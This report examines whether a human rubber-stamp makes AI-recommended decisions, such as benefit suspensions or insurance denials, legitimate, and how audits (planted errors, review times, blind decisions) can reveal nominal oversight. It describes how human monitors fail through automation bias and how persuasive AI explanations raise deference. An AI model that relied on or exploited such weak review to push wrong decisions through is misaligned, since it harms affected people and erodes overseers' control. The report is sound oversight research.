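# Whether a nominal human sign-off makes an AI-recommended decision legitimate

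## What a human sign-off is and the four reasons for wanting a human to decide

Many public agencies and companies now use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whose benefit payment stops, and ask an employee to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer might receive 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, each to suspend a person's payment for suspected fraud. Even without breaks, the officer has only two minutes per case. The officer approves a suspension by clicking a button and may refuse any of them. The question is whether the click makes the suspension legitimate or only puts a human name on a decision the software has in effect already made.

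The benefits officer is invented, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a similar arrangement. It uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed a benefit. Officials then decide the flagged requests. By DWP's count, it paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. DWP gets that figure by comparing officials' decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a random sample, so if officials can see the flag and defer to it, the figure partly measures their deference. A spokesperson quoted in the British magazine Big Issue said that "a member of staff will always make the final decision".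 That is also true of the invented officer, whether or not the officer reads the case.

The legal scholar Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a generative AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agreed with the draft would only have to sign and issue it. A referee who disagreed would revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

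*The right to human decision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some version of the idea that people should be able to get a human decision. This can mean a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making, or a ban on machines making certain kinds of decision. Giving a human the final authority does not settle how closely that human must review the decision.

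### Who signs, and who only watches

A *sign-off* is a human approval that puts an AI recommendation into effect. The *signer* is the person who gives that approval. In a *nominal sign-off*, or rubber-stamping, the signer has the formal power to refuse but does not examine the case.

Not everyone who works alongside an AI system signs off on its decisions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human positions by their causal role. A human is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, a position they liken to a gate. A human is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them, which is more like a switch. One way to tell which position a benefits officer holds would be to send the officer home at noon. If the remaining recommendations stay in the queue and the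 payments continue, the officer was in the loop. If the suspensions go out anyway, the officer was on the loop. Having two minutes to veto a suspension may feel much like having two minutes to approve it, but with a veto, the person's payments stop if the officer does nothing.

Baum and Laux also divide monitoring by when it happens. In synchronous monitoring, a supervisor watches suspensions in real time and can block one before it takes effect. In asynchronous monitoring, someone audits a log of past cases and can only change how the system handles later ones. In anticipatory monitoring, a manager shapes decisions in advance by setting the fraud score at which the software may recommend a suspension, and revises it after seeing results. A benefits office may have people doing all of these jobs, and one person may do several, but only the person who must approve each case gives a sign-off.

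A person whose approval is required may give it without paying attention. Baum and Laux count a mandatory approval as "in the loop" however routine it is. They reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. An officer who clicks without reading is therefore in the loop but provides no oversight. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish apparent from actual human involvement and count a person as in the loop only if that person has meaningful influence over particular cases. By that definition, the same officer is probably not in the loop. An agency's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop is therefore not very informative unless the agency specifies which definition it is using.

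### Two senses of "legitimate"

A decision-maker has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to decide. It has *perceived legitimacy* if the people affected, or the public, regard its decision as rightful. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call perceived legitimacy "descriptive" and trace it to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom authority rested on belief. They argue that perceived legitimacy is not enough, because beliefs can be wrong. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until the misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect automated decisions to produce more such mistakes, because the systems are often proprietary, look objective and soon become too familiar to question.

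A nominal sign-off can easily produce this kind of mistake. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats public recognition as depending on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable. A suspension letter with a paragraph of reasons, an officer's name and an address for appeals appears to be all three, however the officer spent the two minutes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a decision fell as AI involvement rose, and infer that adding a human could make a decision look more legitimate even if the human's justifications were poor. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. That change in attitude would not make the officer's sign-offs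 any better or worse.

The question here is about normative legitimacy, and Stone and Mittelstadt take a narrow view of what can supply it. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who exercises power from how and for what ends, and they hold that legitimacy depends on who exercises it. An excellent investment record, for example, does not entitle someone to run a friend's finances. On this view, good reasons or a sympathetic hearing could not by themselves entitle anyone to decide, because they concern how power is exercised. They can still matter, because Stone and Mittelstadt allow that a grant of power may come with conditions, and that a decision that breaches them falls outside the grant. That seems the right way to think about a benefits agency, which usually already has legal authority to suspend payments. It is doubtful whether that authority covers suspensions that software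 selects and an officer approves without reading.

### The four grounds

A *ground* is a reason to think a decision needs a human decision-maker. The four used here are reason-giving, accountability, standing and empathy. They overlap with three of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues found regulators might want a human to play: justifying decisions, answering for them and protecting the dignity of the people affected. A human could fill some of the other roles, such as slowing a system down or preserving jobs, without deciding anything.

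*Reason-giving* is the claim that a human supplies the considerations that led to the decision, in a form that the affected person can understand and dispute. Without them, Crootof and colleagues point out, a person can hardly choose between living with a decision and contesting it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, holds that giving reasons treats the person as an autonomous agent, and that human decision-makers need reasons for their own actions too. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that we should care how the powerful reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it, as well as what they decided. If so, the officer cannot defend signing a suspension unread by showing that the claimant turned out to have committed fraud. Pasquale exempts simple, low-stakes matters, such as a ticket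 for a driver whom a camera filmed running a red light, but stopping someone's income on suspicion of fraud is neither.

*Accountability* is the claim that a human decision-maker can answer for the decision, by explaining it and by bearing the consequences if it was wrong. Pasquale stresses explanation, and treats an account as a narrative of how and why something was done. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and requires a human to take part in making the decision, rather than supervise from a distance or review outputs afterwards. It argues that a chain of authority ending in an algorithm leaves no person who can answer for the decision. More practically, Crootof and colleagues say that a human might fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The benefits officer has the power but is plainly short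 of time, and how much information the officer has depends on what they open.

*Standing* (not in the sense of a right to sue) is the claim that only some deciders are in a position to judge a person at all, however good their judgments are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base this claim on democratic equality, which they take to require that those who make decisions be open to having such decisions made about them. Unlike the software, the officer could lose the job, claim a benefit or face a suspension. Their main case is the criminal jury, so applying the argument to a benefits office takes a further step. They chose this argument because they expect the claim that humans catch errors machines miss to weaken over time. A related argument is based on dignity. Crootof and colleagues report the view that using an AI system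 for a significant decision objectifies the person, reducing them to a "data shadow".

*Empathy* is the claim that a human, having lived a human life, understands what a decision will do to the person it affects and can take that into account. Pasquale argues that an AI lacks the felt, embodied experience this understanding comes from. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, go further and argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. In the officer's queue, empathy might mean seeing that a claimant who missed two letters during a hospital stay needs a phone call before a suspension. The officer's life experience can affect a case only if the officer learns something about the claimant.

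The legal scholar Huq challenges all four grounds in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which reviews the main arguments for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. Huq argues that human reasoning can be about as opaque as a machine's, that a hurried official who sizes up a claimant may injure that person's dignity more than an impersonal program would, and that nobody has a right to mercy because it is discretionary. Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If Huq is right about a particular ground, a sign-off that fails to satisfy it loses nothing of value. But Huq is arguing against a general entitlement, and a sign-off is used where an agency has already chosen, or accepted a duty, to have a human decide. Someone who agrees with Huq can still ask whether the officer is providing what the agency said it would.

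### Accuracy is a separate matter

The most familiar reason for human review is that people catch mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system named MIDAS that, with no human involved, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds if no reply came. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 44 percent for fraud allegations that a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so review may not account for the whole gap. Even with review, nearly half of the accusations were false, and in a study Huq cites, probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool lowered the accuracy of the whole system.

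A sign-off can therefore improve accuracy without meeting a given ground, or meet the ground while reducing accuracy, so an error count alone is not enough to tell whether the ground is met. Suppose the officer reads only the recommendations and rejects the dozen with impossible dates. Accuracy goes up, but the officer still could not explain any of the other 228 suspensions. Or suppose the officer studies every file, phones every claimant, and is wrong more often than the software. That officer can give reasons and has listened to the claimants, but more of them get the wrong result.

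### Five degrees of engagement

Whether a sign-off makes a decision legitimate depends largely on what the signer does before clicking. The scale below is this report's own ordering of the possibilities.

| Degree | What the signer does | The benefits officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signs unread | Clicks "approve" down the queue without opening anything |
| 1 | Reads only the recommendation | Reads "suspend: undeclared income likely" and approves |
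| 2 | Checks the recommendation against the case file, with time and power to change it | Opens the file to see whether the bank records show the income, and can reject the suspension if they do not |
| 3 | Forms an own view of the file independently of the recommendation | Works through the file, reaches a view on fraud, then compares it with the recommendation |
| 4 | Also hears the person affected | Does all this and asks the claimant about the money before deciding |

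Degrees 0 and 1 are nominal sign-offs. An officer who reads only the recommendation learns what the software proposes, but cannot tell from that whether it is based on an error about the file. Degree 2 requires the officer both to read the file and to have the power to change the outcome, so an officer who studies the file but must approve regardless has not reached it.

The step from 2 to 3 is harder to see from outside because both officers have the file open. It resembles Baum and Laux's distinction between people who could have reached the same judgment by independent means and people whose judgment depends on how the machine represents the case. An officer who opens a file already looking for undeclared income may mistake a loan from a sister for income and miss the note explaining it.

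Two minutes a case is an average, so the degree can vary across the 240 cases. The officer could approve 200 recommendations in twenty seconds each and have about ten minutes for each of the other 40. Some of those 40 claimants might get degree 2 or 3 while the rest get degree 0 or 1, with the same signature and job title on every decision. A higher degree is not always better, since a hearing takes time from other claimants and some disputes depend on a single document.

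Judging a particular sign-off therefore starts with finding out what the signer did in that case. The sign-off can then be tested against each of the four reasons for wanting a human to decide, because the signer's engagement may satisfy one reason but not another. After that, it becomes useful to compare the sign-off with the law, which may require more or less than the four reasons do, and to decide what to change, such as the officer's workload or the suspension itself.

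## How to tell whether the signer engaged with the case

An approval can look the same in an agency's records whether the signer studied the file or never opened it, so finding out which happened takes indirect evidence. Some of that evidence is much easier to get than the rest. What the signer's screen shows and how heavy their workload is are good places to start, because they can rule out engagement before anyone runs an experiment.

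### What the signer can see, change and refuse

If the screen shows "suspend: undeclared income likely" but gives no access to the bank records, even a conscientious officer cannot get past degree 1. If the officer can see the records, the next step is to establish what their answer can change.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies set-ups by how the human's answer can affect the result. It uses the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, which is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Here the outside source is the human, who need not be right or even consistent. A question counts as a "real query" if the program can take different paths depending on the answer, and those paths do not all lead to the same set of possible results. The power to halt the program with no result does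 not count.

The last column of this table applies their three types to the benefits office.

| Type | Real queries | Route planner | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None: the human can only stop the process | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores | The officer approves or refuses a suspension |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the result | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one | The officer chooses between suspending, asking for bank statements and leaving the payment alone |
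| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | Asks when the driver is leaving, then who else is coming, and may end up suggesting the train | The software asks whether a £400 transfer was wages or a loan, recalculates, and asks a further question that depends on the answer |

Mathematically, a program under trivial monitoring computes a total function, so the input alone determines the output. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole case into one question and the human's answer is the output. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can consult the human repeatedly.

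The invented officer can only approve or refuse, which makes this trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues classify the arrangement by what it allows rather than by effort, so this would be true even if the officer read every file to the end. The label seems harsh, since a refusal keeps somebody's income going, and they accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. Endpoint action can also become trivial monitoring. A lender who is free to weigh a credit score against other facts might simply accept everyone above a threshold, so that the score determines the answer.

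Adding questions to the screen may not help, because a fixed list is nearly equivalent to one long question at the end, and the questions may be pointless or the program may not use the replies. Chiodo and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove which type a set-up belongs to, because that means showing that no simpler arrangement would do the same job. A practical substitute is to check whether payments continued in twenty cases where the officer refused a suspension. If the software issued the same recommendations the next morning and a colleague approved them, the refusals did not change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends this kind of after-the-fact analysis of whether reviewers could alter outcomes.

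An officer may also be afraid to use the override that the software provides. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. In one of its examples, advisers at Polish job centres could override a system that sorted the unemployed into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. One useful check is to find out what happened to the last officer who refused many recommendations.

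### Whether there was time

Suppose a case file runs to 3,000 words and the officer reads 250 words a minute. Each file takes 12 minutes to read, so the officer can read at most 40 in full in an eight-hour day. If the officer approves all 240 files in the queue that day, at least 200 people lose their payments without the officer having read their whole file. This estimate is generous to the officer because it leaves no time for thinking, typing or breaks.

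The officer may still have done some checking for those 200 people. Two minutes is enough to read 500 words, and an experienced officer who wants to know whether a bank statement shows wages may need only one page. The EDPS points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. In a simple case, an officer might therefore reach Degree 2 in two minutes, but could hardly reach Degree 3, because an officer forming an independent view cannot know in advance which page matters.

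*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. The time available should be more than a competent reviewer needs. The median also shows when an officer rushes 200 cases to make time for the other 40, because it drops to twenty seconds while the average stays at about two minutes.

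Computer logs can also show which documents the officer opened and for how long. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a similar measure in an experiment on an AI reviewer. The reviewer could see company accounts only one line at a time, so the number of lines it looked up showed how much it had checked. The inference is weaker with people, because a file that stayed open for twelve minutes may have been open during a phone call. Very short times are good evidence that the officer did not read the file, but long times are only weak evidence that they did.

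### Why approval rates mislead

A manager might prefer to count how often the officer refuses. But the same override rate can come from very different reviewing, as with these two offices:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 8 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 16% | 100% |
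| Wrong suspensions that go ahead | 42 | 0 |

Office A's other two overrides reversed correct recommendations. Anyone who saw only the 99% figure would think the two offices were equally careful.

A higher override rate is not necessarily better. An officer who refused 100 of Office A's recommendations at random would catch about five of the 50 wrong ones. The override rate would be ten times higher, but the catch rate would fall to about 10%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not in itself show good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

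The override rate is more useful when the software's error rate is known. An officer has to override a recommendation to correct it, so the share of errors caught can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. In Office A, a 1% override rate and a 5% error rate mean that at most 20% of errors are caught, which can be calculated without reviewing any cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the same logic to an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero, and concludes that the operator is not reviewing. This inference requires enough cases. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, so an officer with no overrides may have had nothing to catch. For a batch of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

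Finding out how many recommendations were wrong is the hard part. An office could draw a random sample of approved suspensions and have experienced staff decide those cases from scratch. In Office A, a sample of 200 would turn up eight or nine errors. The EDPS cautions that such sampling comes after the harm, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

Logging errors as they come to light takes less work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI for research record each defect in its output and whether someone found it during human review or afterwards. A benefits office could likewise record whether the officer, a later check or an appeal exposed each wrong suspension. But the log omits errors that nobody finds. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may fail to object because they do not know the procedure or because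 they fear the consequences. If only 12 of Office A's 42 wrongly suspended claimants appeal, and no other check finds the rest, the log will show that the officer caught 8 of 20 errors, or 40%, when the real rate is 16%.

### Planted errors

An office can avoid this problem by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong in the queue and counting how many the officer refuses. Suppose it plants 60 and the officer refuses 9, a catch rate of 15%. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 8% to 26%, which is wide but enough to conclude that the officer misses most errors of the kind planted. If the office had planted six and the officer had caught one, the interval would run from 3% to 56%, too wide to be much use.

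The result also depends on which errors the office plants. An officer who reads only the recommendation can catch an impossible date in it. The officer has to open the file to catch a recommendation that calls a sister's loan "wages". Omissions are harder still to catch. If a recommendation is accurate but omits a hospital stay recorded on another page, an officer at degree 2 could easily miss it. An audit that used only impossible dates would make a degree 1 officer look thorough. The office should also count refusals of correct recommendations. If the officer also refuses 15% of those, the officer cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

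Airports plant errors on a large scale by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and recording whether the security officer, or screener, notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, as long as the images were hard enough. For scores with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

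Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to carry through. But they caught the planted images more often than the real items, so a 90% score does not mean that a screener would find 90% of actual weapons. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

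A serious problem for any such audit is that signers can learn to recognize the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images had visual flaws or showed implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of the weapons. Benefits officers could similarly learn that planted claimants never have old letters on file.

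Test cases can be disguised better, with more work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a crime laboratory in Houston tests its analysts. A separate quality team invents suspects, addresses and offences, packages the evidence as the police would, and submits it as ordinary work. From 2015 to 2018 the team submitted 973 test cases, and analysts spotted only 51. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), an analyst who identified a test earned a gift card, and one who wrongly suspected a real case owed the director a dollar. One examiner recognised a test by the smell of the gun.

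People who spot a test may behave differently, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason for hiding tests among routine work. Undark reports a 2025 analysis of the Houston data in which firearms examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". The sample was small, other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper. Still, a benefits office would do well to ask officers which cases they suspected were tests and to report those separately.

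Planting errors in live cases also raises an ethical problem. The officer in the example approved 51 of the 60, and if the claimants had been real, 51 people could have lost their income because of a test. The office must therefore block any such approval before it reaches the payment system, or use invented claimants, which is safer but probably makes the test cases easier to spot. If the claimant is real, the case also needs a proper review after the test. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who found a planted image had to examine the bag again without it.

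The tests take time from real claimants too. Six planted cases a day would produce 60 in ten working days, but at two minutes each they would take up 12 minutes a day, enough to read one real file in full. Secret testing also deceives the officers. The airport and the Houston laboratory both let staff know that tests took place, but not which cases were tests, and a benefits office could do the same. It should be slow to punish anyone for the results, because 60 cases may be too few to rank individuals fairly, and a 15% catch rate at two minutes a case may be due more to the workload than to the officer.

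Even a perfect catch rate would show only accuracy. An officer could catch all 60 errors by matching one income figure against one bank record, without weighing any reasons or thinking about the claimant. A catch rate also makes sense only where there is a right answer. Whether a hospital stay excuses two missed letters may be a matter of discretion, in which case the office has no correct answer to check the officer's decision against.

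### Deciding without the recommendation

Another approach is to hide the recommendation from some officers and see whether they decide differently. Suppose two similar groups of officers review the same 100 files, all of which the software has marked for suspension. The group that sees the recommendations suspends 97, and the other group suspends 70. The recommendation has changed the outcome in about 27 cases. Those changes may be improvements if the software detected things the officers missed, so someone still has to examine those cases closely.

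Hiding the word "suspend" would not work in an office like the invented one, where the software sends the officer only suspensions, because the officer would already know what it recommended. The office would have to mix in files that the software had not flagged. DWP officials already decide a random sample of requests as well as the flagged ones, so the DWP could do this by not telling them which requests were flagged.

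The same officer can also provide both decisions by recording a view of the file before the recommendation appears. The EDPS suggests this for work that is not urgent, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking how often reviewers record such a view and how often it differs from the machine's recommendation. An officer who starts out against suspension and switches every time the software recommends it is deferring to the software. However, recording a view first changes how officers work. It may raise them to degree 3 for as long as the test lasts, so it is better as a permanent practice than as a measure of how they worked before.

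The Houston laboratory does something similar with pairs of people. A second firearms examiner studies the evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusion, which Hundl and colleagues call blind verification. A benefits office could have a second officer decide a sample of approved cases the same way. Agreement would suggest that the first officer's decisions do not depend on the software. It would not suggest that either officer was careful, because an officer who suspends anyone with irregular earnings will do so with or without a recommendation.

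### Asking the signer to explain

The remaining check is to ask the officer about a sample of cases. Most should be approvals, since any nominal sign-offs will be among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

The conversation should take place soon after the decision and before the officer reopens the file. It helps to ask what in the file supported the suspension, what counted against it, and what would have changed the officer's mind. An answer that only repeats the recommendation suggests degree 1. A detail that isn't in the recommendation suggests that the officer opened the file, which can be checked in the log.

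An officer's confidence is poor evidence that they engaged with the case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising an AI coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Memory is also an unreliable test, since an officer who read a file properly may not remember it 200 cases later. A fluent officer can also make up good reasons on the spot for a decision they never thought about.

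Despite these weaknesses, an interview can help show what happened in a particular case, which a catch rate cannot settle because it is an average over many cases. A claimant who disputes a suspension needs to know about that suspension. If the log shows that the officer spent ninety seconds on the bank statement, and the officer can explain why a transfer looked like wages and not a loan, that claimant probably got degree 2, whatever happened in the other 239 cases.

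## What signers have done in practice and in experiments

Many governments rely on human review to guard against bad algorithmic decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents and made the first systematic case that such review does not work. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies can do harm because a promise of human review reduces scrutiny of algorithms that may be faulty.

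Whether later evidence supports Green depends on what each study measured. Approval rates and review times are only indirect evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section. The most direct measure is how many of the AI's errors people catch, and most evidence on this comes from experiments.

### Approvals and time in real offices

The strongest evidence of nominal sign-off in a real workplace comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PXDX system compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. The list is fixed and involves no machine learning, but the process resembles sign-off on an AI recommendation because the software picks out mismatches and a Cigna doctor signs the denials. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000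 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, the number of denials nearly rules out review. One doctor's scorecard listed 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. A doctor who spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, which would make these sign-offs degree 0. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payments, and that reviews took place only after patients had received their care. The trade publication Becker's described Cigna's continued objections to the report in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

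These records measure time and volume, and don't show how many of the denials were wrong, but at least one was. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, patients would not have appealed about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials, and no one after the first doctor would have signed off on them. The report prompted a congressional investigation and inquiries by state and federal regulators, according to Healthcare Dive, and a lawsuit in California cited it.

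From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Clerks could change a profile before approving it, but they did so in under 1% of cases, according to official data cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, concludes that the system greatly influenced decisions even though it only made suggestions.

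A rate that low could also mean that the clerks agreed with the profiles. This is harder to believe because 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). But a clerk can find a profile useless without thinking it wrong. In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the researcher Jędrzej Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person.

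The override rate may miss some of those adjustments. Clerks entered the answers to a computer-based interview, choosing from closed lists such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who chose answers to produce a particular profile would have influenced the decision and then approved the result unchanged. The figure of under 1% is therefore good evidence that clerks rarely used the override, but weaker evidence that they rarely influenced the outcome.

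Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, mainly because parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it used. The government scrapped the system in December 2019, for reasons that had little to do with how the clerks used it.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined algorithms used in benefits administration at 11 local councils and found no evidence of harm. Local Government Lawyer quotes the ICO's understanding that "there is meaningful human involvement before any final decision". Many of the suppliers described their products as simple algorithms that reduced paperwork. The ICO's understanding is weaker evidence than a measurement of how often reviewers catch errors, but it is a reason not to assume that human review in every benefits office works as it did at Cigna.

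### When the recommendation is wrong

Experimenters can plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them people correct. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

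| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so giving a signer access to the evidence does not remove the bias. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The exact percentages may not apply in a hospital, where a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would probably not stay in use for long.

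A real system can also work well for months and then fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people would notice. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. As a further clue, the pictures in the last block came from different recordings than the sounds.

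Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

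Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the system's. This practice, which the previous section described as a way to detect deference, did not prevent it in this experiment, though supporters hope it will. The participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still judge the sounds. But after seeing the system's wrong answers, they gave up enough of their own correct ones that their final accuracy in the last block was 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first.

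Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. The participants' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the system. If that is right, an officer can reach degree 3 by forming an independent view and then abandon it as soon as the software disagrees.

With only 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap is not enough to conclude that deciding first does harm. The participants worked in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and few other facts to go on. The system's accuracy fell in the same order for everyone, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to tell what caused the result in the last block. However, the finding that people failed to notice the decline fits with *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts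 an AI's suggestions.

Training may not solve the problem either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The training had covered how to spot such errors, but AI-Rx reports that it did not prevent automation bias.

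The pattern appears in hiring as well as medicine. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios. The 90% figure measures agreement with the AI, so it does not by itself show how many of the same candidates people would have chosen anyway.

### What a written explanation does

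An officer who sees only "suspend: undeclared income likely" has little to examine, so it seems natural to have the software give reasons. Lane and Boussioux (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this in a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries in a global health competition. The group included 72 experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, and the other 156 were non-experts. Some participants worked alone, some saw pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, now an old model, and the rest saw the same kind of recommendation with written reasons.

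Over 3,002 decisions, people who had AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. Written reasons increased their reliance on the AI, and people followed its recommendation more often when the reasons were more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria. This is worrying because a language model can write a persuasive and consistent explanation of a wrong answer.

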